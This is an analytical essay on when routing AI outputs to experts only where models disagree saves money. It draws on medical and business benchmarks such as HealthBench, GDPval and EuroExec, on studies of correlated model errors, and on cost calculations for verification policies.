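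You can't tell which of these causes is at work from the rate at which experts agree. Suppose two doctors give the same advice 71% of the time. This would happen if every question had a right answer and each doctor independently missed it about 18% of the time. It would also happen if nobody made mistakes but 18% of doctors had a different attitude to risk from the rest. A larger panel will find the right answer more often if the doctors are making mistakes, but if they have different attitudes to risk, it will only measure more precisely how many doctors hold each one.

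### 60,896 marks from physicians

HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is a large public record of doctors judging medical advice from AI. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that OpenAI worked with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. The benchmark has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric in which physicians listed what a good reply should include or avoid. GPT-4.1 judges whether a model's reply meets each criterion.

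OpenAI also had physicians mark replies, to test the AI grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks, made by 186 physicians. Each mark records whether a reply met one of 34 general criteria. In 94% of cases, exactly two physicians marked the same reply on the same criterion. Physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

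The physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, but 77% of all the marks were "met", so two physicians who ignored the replies and marked 77% of them "met" at random would agree about 65% of the time. The actual agreement rate is only about a third of the way from 65% to 100%. If every criterion had a right answer, one of the two marks would be wrong whenever two physicians disagreed, so at least about 11% of the marks would be wrong.

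Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the marks. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians didn't seem to agree more within their own specialty, but this test is weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked.

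Missing facts mattered more. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians split |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This may be because the physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not deciding what the patient should do. For an uncertain question, the criterion may be that the reply admits the uncertainty, and two doctors who would treat the patient differently can easily agree on that. Consistent with this, criteria about hedging had the lowest disagreement rate of any group, 19.2%. The table is therefore good evidence for asking the patient more questions before paying for more doctors, but weak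 evidence that doctors agree about treatment when medicine has no clear answer.

Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, since the labels for uncertainty account for only about 3% of the variation. Some of it may come from individual physicians judging inconsistently, but no physician marked the same case twice, so this can't be measured. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline slide again repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time.

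GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as much as they agreed with one another, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Both levels of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, apparently on a stricter measure than the 77.5% above. This makes the model a reasonable substitute for one more physician, at a tiny fraction of the price. But when two physicians disagree, a model that is only as good as a typical physician just adds a third vote, which is often unreliable.

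*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians mark replies. The junior group had 90 doctors, 80 of them residents still in training, and the senior group had 45, all at attending level or above. A GPT-5.1 grader scored 0.779 for its match with the junior group and 0.738 for its match with the senior group, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The gap is small, but it shows that a grader's measured agreement with physicians depends on which physicians it is compared with.

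### A dose a hundred times too high

A rubric lets physicians decide once, before any dispute arises, what a good answer must contain. A cheap model can then apply the rubric as often as needed. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 made 41,180 separate decisions to do this, which would have been a very large job for physicians.

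This works only for errors that the rubric's author expected. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two replies that differ only in a dose, which is safe in one and a hundred times higher in the other. Both get almost the same score because no criterion covers the dose.

To find out how common this is, they had another model insert a single clinical error into each of a set of replies by OpenAI's o3, then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric and grader. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original won 59.9% of the comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, when chance would give 50%. The rubrics did little better than chance on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases that *InclusionMed* (2026) describes as responses to clinicians' professional queries. The rubrics there averaged about two criteria per question,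 compared with eleven on HealthBench.

Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 of the altered replies, with two reviewers for each reply. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on this for 69% of the replies. They agreed strongly about wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics were worst at catching. So debatable errors don't explain all of the rubrics' failures.

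Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With a criterion added for each known type of error, the grader caught 91% of invented studies but also often called real studies invented. Searching for evidence on each claim caught the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties. It also flagged something in 55% of the original replies, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct.

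Comparing two models' answers might help with this particular weakness. If one reply recommends 5 milligrams and the other 500, the conflict is visible whether or not anyone wrote a criterion about the dose, and a drug reference will settle it cheaply. (It won't be visible if both models give the same wrong dose.)

Like an answer key, a rubric saves money only when it is used to grade many answers. A doctor could usually answer one patient's question in the time it takes to write a rubric for it. General criteria can be reused across questions, but in Farrow and colleagues' tests they picked out the original reply 54% of the time, compared with 61% for criteria written for the specific question.

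A rubric can also hide a choice of values. HealthBench's criteria carry between −10 and +10 points. Whoever sets the points decides how bad an unnecessary trip to the emergency department is compared with a missed warning, and a patient who would weigh the two differently never learns that this choice was made. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, in which the model that writes the rubrics is instructed to test the reasoning, not the conclusion, wherever a claim is debatable. This is fairer, but two well-argued replies with opposite advice can then both get full marks, so the patient still doesn't know what to do.

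### An hour and forty-nine minutes per review

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has the best figures on what an expert verdict costs in ordinary office work. It includes 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a legal document or a sales forecast, from 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are published. The experts who wrote and judged the tasks had at least four years' experience and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants got to contribute tasks.

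For each judgement, an expert in the occupation read the request and reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. One piece was by a human professional and the others were by models. A review took 109 minutes on average, or $86 at the median wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues note that experts this experienced would cost more, and the $86 also excludes the cost of finding them.

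A professional took 404 minutes on average to do the task from scratch, so judging the work took more than a quarter of that time. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a person. But if an expert reviews the result and redoes the task whenever the model's version is worse than a human's, the whole process is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-4o, whose work was worse, the process was slower than working without AI. Both models are old now, and experts would redo a better model's work less often, but better work doesn't by itself shorten the 109 minutes of review.

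Two experts who judged the same piece of work agreed 70.8% of the time, with half credit when only one of them called it a tie. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Tossing a coin would produce agreement of about 50%, so the grader's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'. The grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's more capable models, possibly because it is based on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own output.

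Experts also agreed less often about stronger models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. If that pattern has continued, two experts judging today's best models would agree less than 70.8% of the time, and each verdict would be less reliable but still cost $86.

Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human version. In 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred GPT-5's version. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". For work of that kind, the loss from picking the wrong version may well be smaller than the cost of finding out which is better.

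### Two grades for one memo

Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, chose questions on which a good answer is a matter of judgement. Forty-seven professionals wrote 413 questions about European business, based on cases they knew, each with a checklist of five to ten points that a good answer should cover. Six models answered every question. Two evaluators from the same field scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, marked it against the checklist and ranked the six answers. The evaluation took each evaluator about five hours per question, or more than 4,000 hours in all.

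One question comes from the head of a German grocery chain with €12 billion in revenue and a profit margin of 6% before interest, tax and depreciation. The board wants a 7% margin and 20% more revenue within five years. The company can open 300 stores in northern Italy, form a joint venture with an Italian supermarket, or invest mainly in its German stores and try 40 leased stores in Italy. Its debt is 3.5 times its annual profit on this measure and mustn't exceed 4 times.

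Part of the problem is arithmetic. Annual profit is €720 million, so the company can borrow another €360 million, but the 300 stores would cost €1.45 billion, which is more than it can borrow up front. Choosing between the other two plans is harder because it depends on forecasts, such as how much automation would save, and on how much risk the board is willing to take to enter a new market.

One model recommended concentrating on Germany. The evaluators graded its memo as follows.

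| | First evaluator | Second evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | 5 | 3 |
| Reasoning | 2 | 1 |
| Practicality | 5 | 2 |
| Communication | 5 | 2 |
| Fit with local conditions | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Checklist points, of 8 | 2 | 1.5 |

One evaluator thought the memo was good but its reasoning weak, and the other thought it was poor throughout, yet their checklist marks nearly match. The checklist covers things a reader can find on the page, such as a clear recommendation and an estimate of labour costs with and without Italy. It doesn't specify which plan is right. A memo favouring the joint venture and one favouring Germany could both score 8 out of 8, so the checklist wouldn't settle a disagreement between two models about the plan.

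The same pattern appears across the whole set. The correlation between two evaluators' scores was 0.29 for the five qualities and 0.52 for the checklist. Ignoring ties, their rankings imply that they put any two answers in the same order about 67% of the time. These evaluators had relevant experience and ample time, so their disagreement is hard to attribute to carelessness.

Arnal and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro do the evaluators' job, and its rankings agreed with an individual evaluator's about 73% of the time, more often than the evaluators agreed with one another. They call this an artifact, because the model gave the best answers higher scores than people did and the worst answers lower ones. This isn't convincing, since stretching the scores doesn't change their order. It seems more likely that the model's scores are less erratic than one person's and so closer to the average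 view. That makes the model useful for ranking other models over 413 questions, but less useful to a board that needs to know why two sensible people read the same memo so differently.

For 33 of the questions, the authors also wrote an ideal answer, and two other experts judged it blind alongside the models' answers. An answer counted as solving the question if it averaged at least 3 on the five qualities and covered at least 60% of the checklist. The human answers met this standard 92.4% of the time. Fable 5, the best model, met it 39.4% of the time on the same 33 questions and 56.9% on the full set. The judges ranked the human answer first 74% of the time.

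Much of this gap came from the test's design. The people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists, so they knew what to cover. They had also rewritten their questions, about 30 times on average, until a small model covered no more than 60% of the checklist. The rankings are better evidence because they also reflect the evaluators' preferences, though the checklist they had just marked probably influenced them. The Decoder reports the opposite result on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored answers written by physicians. The difference between these results may depend as much on who wrote the criteria, and who knew them when answering, as on the abilities of doctors, managers and models.

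### Three experts or five

If experts disagree because some of them make mistakes, adding experts and taking a majority vote improves accuracy, but slowly. Suppose the question has two possible answers and each expert is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three experts is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), for a total of 78.4%. The table extends this calculation to more experts and includes a fee of $86 per expert. The last column shows how much a wrong answer must cost for the last two experts added to be worth their fees.

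| Experts | Majority is right | Total fees | Loss that justifies the last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | $86 | |
| 3 | 78.4% | $258 | $2,050 |
| 5 | 83.7% | $430 | $3,250 |
| 7 | 87.4% | $602 | $4,640 |

Five experts cost five times as much as one and still leave a verdict error of about 16%. Asking the experts one at a time and stopping once the majority can't change gives the same verdicts for less. A panel of three then needs 2.4 experts on average, and a panel of five needs 3.9. Reviewers of medical literature do this when they call in a third person only if the first two disagree.

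Real experts don't judge independently, because they read the same textbooks, follow the same guidelines and often trained under the same people. Suppose that on half of all questions, shared training leads all five experts to the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, while on the other half they judge independently. The panel's verdict is then wrong 23% of the time, compared with 16% if they judged every question independently. On the questions where they think alike, the panel is unanimous even when it is wrong, so the extra four experts increase confidence in the verdict without making it more accurate.

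Voting can even make things worse. If a question misleads most experts, so that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time. The referees of mathematical proofs were partly protected from this, because one referee who finds a real gap can persuade the others by pointing to it. A doctor with an unpopular opinion about a patient's risk seldom has such decisive evidence.

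The same calculation means something different when experts differ in their values. If 60% of cardiologists would rather risk a bleed than a stroke and 40% prefer the reverse, a panel of five will side with the 60% about two times in three. The patient's advice then depends on which five cardiologists are on the panel, and it would be odd to call the other third of panels wrong.

### Sending experts only the disagreements

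Advice looks very well suited to disagreement routing, because an expert's time is expensive and limited and should go where it is most likely to change the answer. The experts' own mistakes strengthen the case. When two equally good models disagree on a yes-or-no question, an expert who is right 70% of the time lowers the error rate from 50% to 30%. If the expert's answer costs $86, it is worth buying when a wrong answer would cost more than $430. But if the models agree and are wrong only 10% of the time, letting the same expert overrule them would triple the error rate, and even a panel of five such experts would raise it to 16%.

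Two models never write identical reports, so somebody first has to pick out the advice that matters, such as whether to take the drug or which plan to adopt. This is easy in the grocery chain's case, because the chain listed its options, but harder when a patient asks what to do about being tired all the time.

Telling each model that somebody disagrees and letting it think again would be cheaper, but it lowered accuracy in Tang and Lin's *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026). They tested this on 1,989 yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to contain the answer. After a model answered, they told it that another assistant, a specialist in the field, disagreed, but gave no reason. Accuracy fell for all five models in the main test, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points.

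An example with 100 answers, 90 of them right, shows the cause. If the model abandons 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, it loses nine right answers and gains three. To break even, it would have to abandon 90% of its wrong answers, nine times its rate for right ones. In general, the rate for wrong answers must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times the rate for right ones, where *a* is the share of answers that were right to begin with. Of the models that Tang and Lin tested, including four newer ones on a smaller set, only Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded its break-even ratio.

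In their experiment, however, the imaginary specialist contradicted every answer, right or wrong. When two equally good models really disagree on a yes-or-no question, each is right about half the time, so the ratio needed is only 1. Every model in their main experiment exceeded that, changing wrong answers more readily than right ones. Reconsidering might therefore help a little in real disputes, but it would hardly settle them. A model that changes 20% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones would go from 50% right to 55%.

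The most serious objection to routing is that a disagreement between models may mean the question has no single right answer. The calculations above then don't apply, because there is no error rate for an expert to reduce. If the dispute about the blood thinner comes down to how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed, the cardiologist who decides is only substituting her own preference for the patient's. The company pays $86 or $430 for a decision that was the patient's to make, when asking him would have cost almost nothing.

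It helps to ask experts for their estimates separately from their advice. Each cardiologist could first say how many strokes and bleeds she expects among 100 such men, and then what she would recommend. If the estimates differ, someone is missing a fact or making a mistake, so it makes sense to look for the fact and then, if necessary, consult more experts. If only the recommendations differ, the patient should choose. A board can do the same with its advisers by asking for a profit forecast for each plan before asking which plan they prefer.

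Routing can't do any of this when the models agree. Two models trained to be cautious in similar ways may both tell the man to take the drug, and he will never learn that another patient with the same heart condition and risks might reasonably have refused it.

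## Comparing the cases: where disagreement routing saves most and least

The table compares the seven cases. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Case | Settler | Main cost | Delay | Source of verdict error | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Test suite | Writing good tests; $1.60 per task to strengthen old ones | Seconds per test | Weak tests (20% of accepted patches failed stronger ones) and tests that are too strict | Saying what the request meant; choosing between working patches |
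| Formal mathematics | Lean's kernel | Stating the question and finding a proof; $5 to $1,384 per success, not counting failures | Up to 72 hours per attempt | A formal statement that differs from the original (4% of items in one study) | Comparing the two statements |
| Research proofs in prose | Two or three referees | About a day and a half of reading per proof | Twelve weeks for 39 proofs | Gaps that referees miss (rate: –) | Reading every step; checking credit |
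| Factual questions | Source document | Searching and reading; 7 to 49 cents per answer | 7 to 29 minutes per answer | Copied sources; checkers that accept unsupported claims (36% in one test) | Saying what the question meant; judging the source |
| Molecular simulation | DFT calculation | 10 to 1,000 CPU-hours per structure | Hours | Approximations in DFT (rate: –) | Choosing the reference method; interpreting experiments |
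| Literature screening | Reader with written criteria | 45 seconds per record | 126 working hours for 10,000 records | Missed studies (13% for a single reader) | Writing the criteria; reading full papers |
| Clinical and business advice | Experienced professional | $86 per review | 109 minutes | Experts who disagree (29% of judgements) | Choosing between values |

By the break-even rule, a high settling cost alone doesn't make disagreement routing worthwhile.

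### The most that routing can save

The following calculation extends the break-even rule. It is original arithmetic and doesn't come from any of the cited works.

Let *d* be the share of items in dispute. The default answer's overall error rate is then *e* = (1 − *d*)*p1* + *d* × *p2*. Compared with checking nothing, routing saves *d*(*p2* × *L* − *c*) per item. Compared with checking everything, it saves (1 − *d*)(*c* − *p1* × *L*). The first saving falls as checks get more expensive and the second rises, so the smaller of the two is greatest where they are equal. That happens when *c*/*L* = *e*, and the saving there is

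*d*(1 − *d*)(*p2* − *p1*)*L*.

With *d* = 20%, *p1* = 2%, *p2* = 50% and *L* = $1,000, routing saves the most, $76.80 per item, when the settling cost is $116. At that price, checking nothing and checking everything both cost $116 per item, while routing costs $39.20.

The next table changes this example one condition at a time. Each saving is measured against the better of checking nothing and checking everything.

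| Change to the example | Settling cost | Saving per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | $116 | $76.80 |
| Checks are nearly free | $25 | $4.00 |
| 95% of items are in dispute | $476 | $22.80 |
| Disputed defaults are wrong 10% of the time | $36 | $12.80 |
| The settler is wrong 30% of the time | $116 | $16.80 |

In the third and fourth rows, the settling cost is the one that gives the greatest saving under the new conditions.

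If the settler's verdict error *r* is 5%, each check costs an extra $50 in wrong verdicts, so the greatest saving is still $76.80 but occurs at a price of $66 per check. Once *r* exceeds the default's error rate of 11.6%, even free checks can't save that much.

This also means a fixed settler becomes less useful as the models improve. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports a similar reversal, in which the same outside evidence improved weaker models but made stronger ones worse.

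No signal can save more than *e*(1 − *e*)*L*, or about $103 in the example. Disagreement would save that much if the models disagreed on every item where the default was wrong and on no others. Real disagreement saves only a fraction of this, equal to the share of wrong answers disputed minus the share of right answers disputed. In the example, that fraction is 86% minus 11%, or 75%.

### Multiple choice, trivia and school mathematics

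This fraction varies between tasks. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used small open models to test whether a second model could show which of the first model's answers were wrong. The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice exams), TriviaQA (trivia) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

They compared several signals. The simplest was whether the two models gave different answers. Another was the second model's surprise, meaning how low a probability it assigned to the words of the first model's answer. Measuring surprise takes less compute because the second model only has to read the answer, not write its own.

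Their score, AUROC, is the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, counting ties as half. A useless signal scores 0.5. For a signal with only two values, such as "same" and "different", doubling its AUROC and subtracting 1 gives the fraction of the ceiling. The last column shows their results converted this way.

| Task | Surprise | Different answers | Share of ceiling, different answers |
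|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.749 | 0.756 | 51% |
| TriviaQA, with a text to read | 0.679 | 0.782 | 56% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.761 | 0.789 | 58% |
| GSM8K | 0.623 | 0.898 | 80% |

With the same 11.6% error rate and $1,000 loss as before, these fractions would give a maximum saving of about $53 per item on MMLU and $82 on GSM8K. Reading the first model's answer was almost as informative as writing a second one on multiple choice, but much less informative on school mathematics.

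These figures probably overstate the value of disagreement routing, because the second model was always the more accurate of the pair. The scores measure how well disagreement finds the weaker model's errors, but a sensible user would take the stronger model's answer by default. In one GSM8K pair, the models were right 37% and 90% of the time, so they must have disagreed on at least 53% of the questions. The better model was wrong on only 10% of all questions, so it was wrong in at most 19% of the disputes, and the rest came only from the smaller model's mistakes.

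The best choice of second model also depends on the task. On MMLU, the surprise of a similarly sized model from another family was as informative as that of a much stronger model. On TriviaQA, a stronger model usually helped, presumably because it had learned facts that the first one hadn't. A second model adds little if it lacks the same facts as the first. When Mistral-7B answered trivia questions and the almost equally accurate Qwen-7B read the answers, Qwen's surprise scored 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own uncertainty scored 0.847 on the same questions.

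Lu and colleagues found a similar division when models judged answers as correct or incorrect. They measured verifier gain, the accuracy of the answers a verifier accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. If 60% of all answers are right and 80% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 20 percentage points. Gains were higher for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for commonsense, science and social-science questions. Matrix multiplication is also mathematical, but checking a product offered no comparable shortcut over computing it.

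Verifier gain can be used in the formula above. If "agreed" means "accepted by the verifier", the gain is *e* − *p1*, and the maximum saving is the gain × the share of answers accepted × *L*. In the worked example, that is 9.6% × 80% × $1,000 = $76.80.

Lu and colleagues also found that gains were smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when it checked a model from another family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more readily one accepted the other's mistakes.

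### Better models share more of their mistakes

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

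Newer work finds the same in other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models judge which of two replies was better. Errors by frontier models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means independent and 1 means always wrong together. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight one was 0.07.

The effect on routing is easy to calculate for two equally good models and a choice between two answers. If each is wrong with probability *e* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the greatest saving is

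*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*e*)(1 − *ρ*)*L*.

A correlation of 0.42 therefore removes 42% of the saving. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, with *L* = $1,000, the maximum saving is $72 if their errors are independent, $67 at a correlation of 0.07, and $42 at 0.42. *p1* rises from 1.2% with independent errors to 5.3% at 0.42. The open-weight judges were less accurate on this test, so more of the disputes would come from an open-weight partner's own mistakes. Such a partner is therefore not necessarily right for every frontier model.

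Models' wrong answers can overlap much more in a specialist subject. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

A reader with the statute could therefore nearly always find the right one among the 15 answers, if the question reached them. If every question without a unanimous answer went to a reader, shared errors would go undetected on at most 1.6% of all questions. But 15 models will rarely be unanimous on hard questions, so the reader might have to settle a large share of them. Adding models reduces shared errors but raises *d*, and under the formula the saving eventually shrinks.

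Some wrong options attract almost any model that doesn't know the answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by comparing each pair's agreement on wrong answers with how strongly other models converge on one wrong answer to the same question. The adjustment matters when choosing a second model, because switching to a different one won't help if every model chooses the same wrong option. It doesn't change *p1*, because disagreement routing misses shared errors whatever their cause.

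Shared errors are rarer when the whole panel has to agree, but they still occur. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer that differed from the key on 6 of 198 problems. After inspection, the paper counted four of the six as real shared errors, or 2% of all the problems. In one, all four models gave an energy per mole and the key gave it per gram. That is partly a disagreement about how to read the question, but routing would have missed it just as it would miss a mistake in chemistry.

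A smaller comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), tested four models from two companies on 46 difficult science questions. On six questions, all four were wrong, though not necessarily with the same answer. When models from the two companies shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident in it. This pattern wasn't statistically significant, so it adds only a little to the larger studies.

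### Accept, reject or check

Whether models agree sorts answers into only two groups, but a cheap check that scores each answer's probability of being correct allows a finer rule. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best policy then has two thresholds. It rejects answers that score below the lower threshold, accepts those that score above the upper one and sends the rest to an expensive check. The proof assumes that the expensive check is always right and that the scores are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

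Suppose using a wrong answer costs $1,000, throwing away a right one costs $400, and a check costs $100. At a score of 0.95, accepting the answer has an expected cost of $50, so a check isn't worth buying. At 0.6, accepting costs $400 on average and rejecting costs $240, so the $100 check is cheapest. At 0.1, rejecting is cheapest, with an expected cost of $40. Checking is therefore the cheapest option only for scores between 0.25 and 0.9. If a check cost more than about $286, it would always be cheaper to accept or reject each answer without checking.

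A check's scores have to be calibrated and also sharp, meaning that many of them lie close to 0 or 1. A check that gives every answer the same average score can be perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use it to decide which answers to trust.

The saving therefore depends on the task. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every proposed digit solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 resource-intensive checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method solved 43.1% with 2.87 of these checks, 46% fewer. The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. There, the method reached 60% accuracy with 2 checks per problem, while checking everything reached 63.5% with 2.8.

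The Sudoku results also show how quickly the value of extra checks can fall. With no expensive checks, the system solved 33.6% of puzzles. An average of 2.06 checks per puzzle raised this to 42.1%, or one more puzzle solved for every 24 checks. From there to checking everything, the system solved only one more puzzle for every 155 extra checks.

In practice, the system has to learn its thresholds, and it can't detect that it is accepting too many bad answers if it never checks the ones it accepts. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also send a small random share of the clearly accepted and clearly rejected answers to the expensive check. Disagreement routing needs a random audit of agreed answers for the same reason.

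The method limits the average error rate over all questions, so it could still do badly on one subject if it does well on others. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, address the related problem that a single cheap check may become overconfident when the questions get harder. Their system chooses among several checks as questions arrive, and each score depends partly on how many of the model's other attempts gave the same answer. They report better accuracy at lower cost than with either of two fixed checks.

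### When the stronger model disagrees with itself

A disagreement is worth settling only if the settler is likely to improve on the default answer. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, apply this to a small model that can pass questions to a stronger one. Their score for a question is

(chance that the strong model disagrees with the small model's answer) − (chance that two answers from the strong model disagree).

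Suppose the small model answers "12" to two questions. On the first, the strong model answers "15" in 95% of its attempts and "16" in the rest. It always disagrees with the small model, and two of its own answers differ 9.5% of the time, so the score is 1 − 0.095 = 0.905. On the second, the strong model spreads its answers evenly over five numbers, one of which is 12. It disagrees with the small model 80% of the time and with itself 80% of the time, so the score is 0. Both questions look worth passing on if judged by disagreement with the small model alone, even though the strong model would only be guessing on the second.

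The score estimates how much more likely the strong model is to be right than the small one. It treats the strong model's spread of answers as the true probability of each answer, so in the second question every number has a 20% chance of being right, whichever model gives it. The estimate gets worse as the strong model's confidence becomes less reliable. If the strong model is confidently wrong, the score is high and the question goes to the strong model for no benefit, unless the small model confidently makes the same mistake. In that case the score is close to 0 and the question is never passed on.

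To avoid calling the strong model on every question, Noorani and colleagues trained a predictor for each of the two terms, using only the models' answers. The table shows accuracy when the system sent 20% of the questions to the strong model. "Perfect routing" is the accuracy a system could achieve if each model's chance of being right were known.

| Task | Small model alone | Plain disagreement | Corrected disagreement | Perfect routing |
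|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 38.0% | 46.4% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| Spider, database queries | 49.9% | 60.5% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| AceCode, programming | 44.7% | 51.8% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

The correction helped a lot in mathematics and hardly at all with database queries and code. Even in mathematics, its advantage depended on the setting. When the small model made eight attempts at each question and half the questions could be passed on, counting how often its attempts agreed gave 69.4%, compared with 68.6% for corrected disagreement.

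A stronger model settled the disagreements in these tests, so the results don't directly measure expert review. The same subtraction might still be useful with people. If two doctors disagree about as often as either disagrees with a model's answer, asking another doctor probably won't improve the answer. Testing this would take repeated expert judgements on the same questions, which cost far more than repeated answers from a model.

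### Where each case falls

For a few of the case studies, the published figures are enough to calculate the greatest saving. The table shows it for a loss of $1,000, assuming a reliable settler. The last column shows what the ratio of the cost of a wrong answer to the cost of a check has to be for routing to be the best policy.

| Test | In dispute | *p1* | *p2* | Greatest saving per item | Loss, in multiples of a check |
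|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules unlike the training data | 58% | 1% | 44% | $104 | 2.3 to 81 |
| Molecules, newer models | 50% | 32% | 48% | $38 | 2.1 to 3.1 |
| Claims checked against documents | 15% | 16% | 45% | $38 | 2.2 to 6.4 |
| Screening for a review about gaze | 8% | 4% | 15% | $9 | 6.5 to 26 |
| Yes-or-no research problems | 0% | 42% | – | $0 | never |

(The savings use unrounded rates. The screening figures are approximate, count only missed studies as errors and compare two runs of one model.)

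**Molecular simulation** has the best measured result, but it applies in one of the narrowest ranges of conditions. The data support routing when the models face unfamiliar molecules, and much less when the models are newer and broadly trained. The loss from a bad prediction is an assumption in both rows. It may range from nothing, for one discarded candidate, to days of wasted computing in a long simulation.

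Disagreement routing saves least on **research proofs**, because comparing conclusions doesn't test the proofs. This ranking is based on data, but only from 12 solutions to four problems. Comparing individual steps might work better, but nobody has measured that.

Savings on **factual questions** fall in the middle of the range when a person has to decide whether a document supports a claim, based on 495 claims with human labels. If an automatic lookup can settle the question reliably for 7 cents, there is little reason to use routing. With *p1* at an assumed 1%, looking up every answer would save money whenever a mistake costs more than $7.

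In **literature screening**, the saving depends heavily on the review. At 45 seconds per check, the range in the table means routing was best for the review about gaze only if avoiding a missed study was worth less than about 20 minutes of a reader's time. Hardly any research team would value a study so little, so people should read all the records. In the two reviews with precise criteria, at most about 1% of the unanimous exclusions were wrong, so leaving them unchecked makes sense if avoiding a missed study is worth less than 75 minutes of reading. In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' review, the limit was about 11 hours. These limits come from data, but the value of a missed study is a judgement, and the reviews with precise criteria don't report *p2*.

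**Code** has no row because none of the studies measured *p1* and *p2* for programs written by two different models. Where code falls in this comparison is therefore an assumption. When good tests already exist, running them costs so little that every program should be tested, whether or not the models agree. Routing becomes more attractive when the tests leave a question that the author or a maintainer has to answer. Even then, programs that agree can share a mistake.

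**Formal mathematics** falls outside the useful range once the proof is in Lean, because the kernel can check everything. Routing can only save on the experts who compare formal statements with the originals. If 4% of translations are wrong, as in the best study, a perfect signal would save at most about $41 per item for a $1,000 loss. At the 20% failure rate in another study, the maximum is about $161. We don't know how close two independent translations would come to either maximum.

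Routing looks excellent for **clinical and business advice**, mostly because of assumptions. Suppose two equally good models answer a yes-or-no question and are wrong on 10% of the answers on which they agree, while experts err independently 18% of the time, the rate that would explain their 71% agreement. At $86 per verdict, routing is then the best policy whenever a wrong answer costs more than about $269. This holds however high the loss, because letting the expert overrule agreed answers would raise their error rate from 10% to 18%. The price and the rate of agreement between experts come from data, but the models' error rates are assumed. The calculation also assumes that every question has a right answer, without which *p2* has no meaning.
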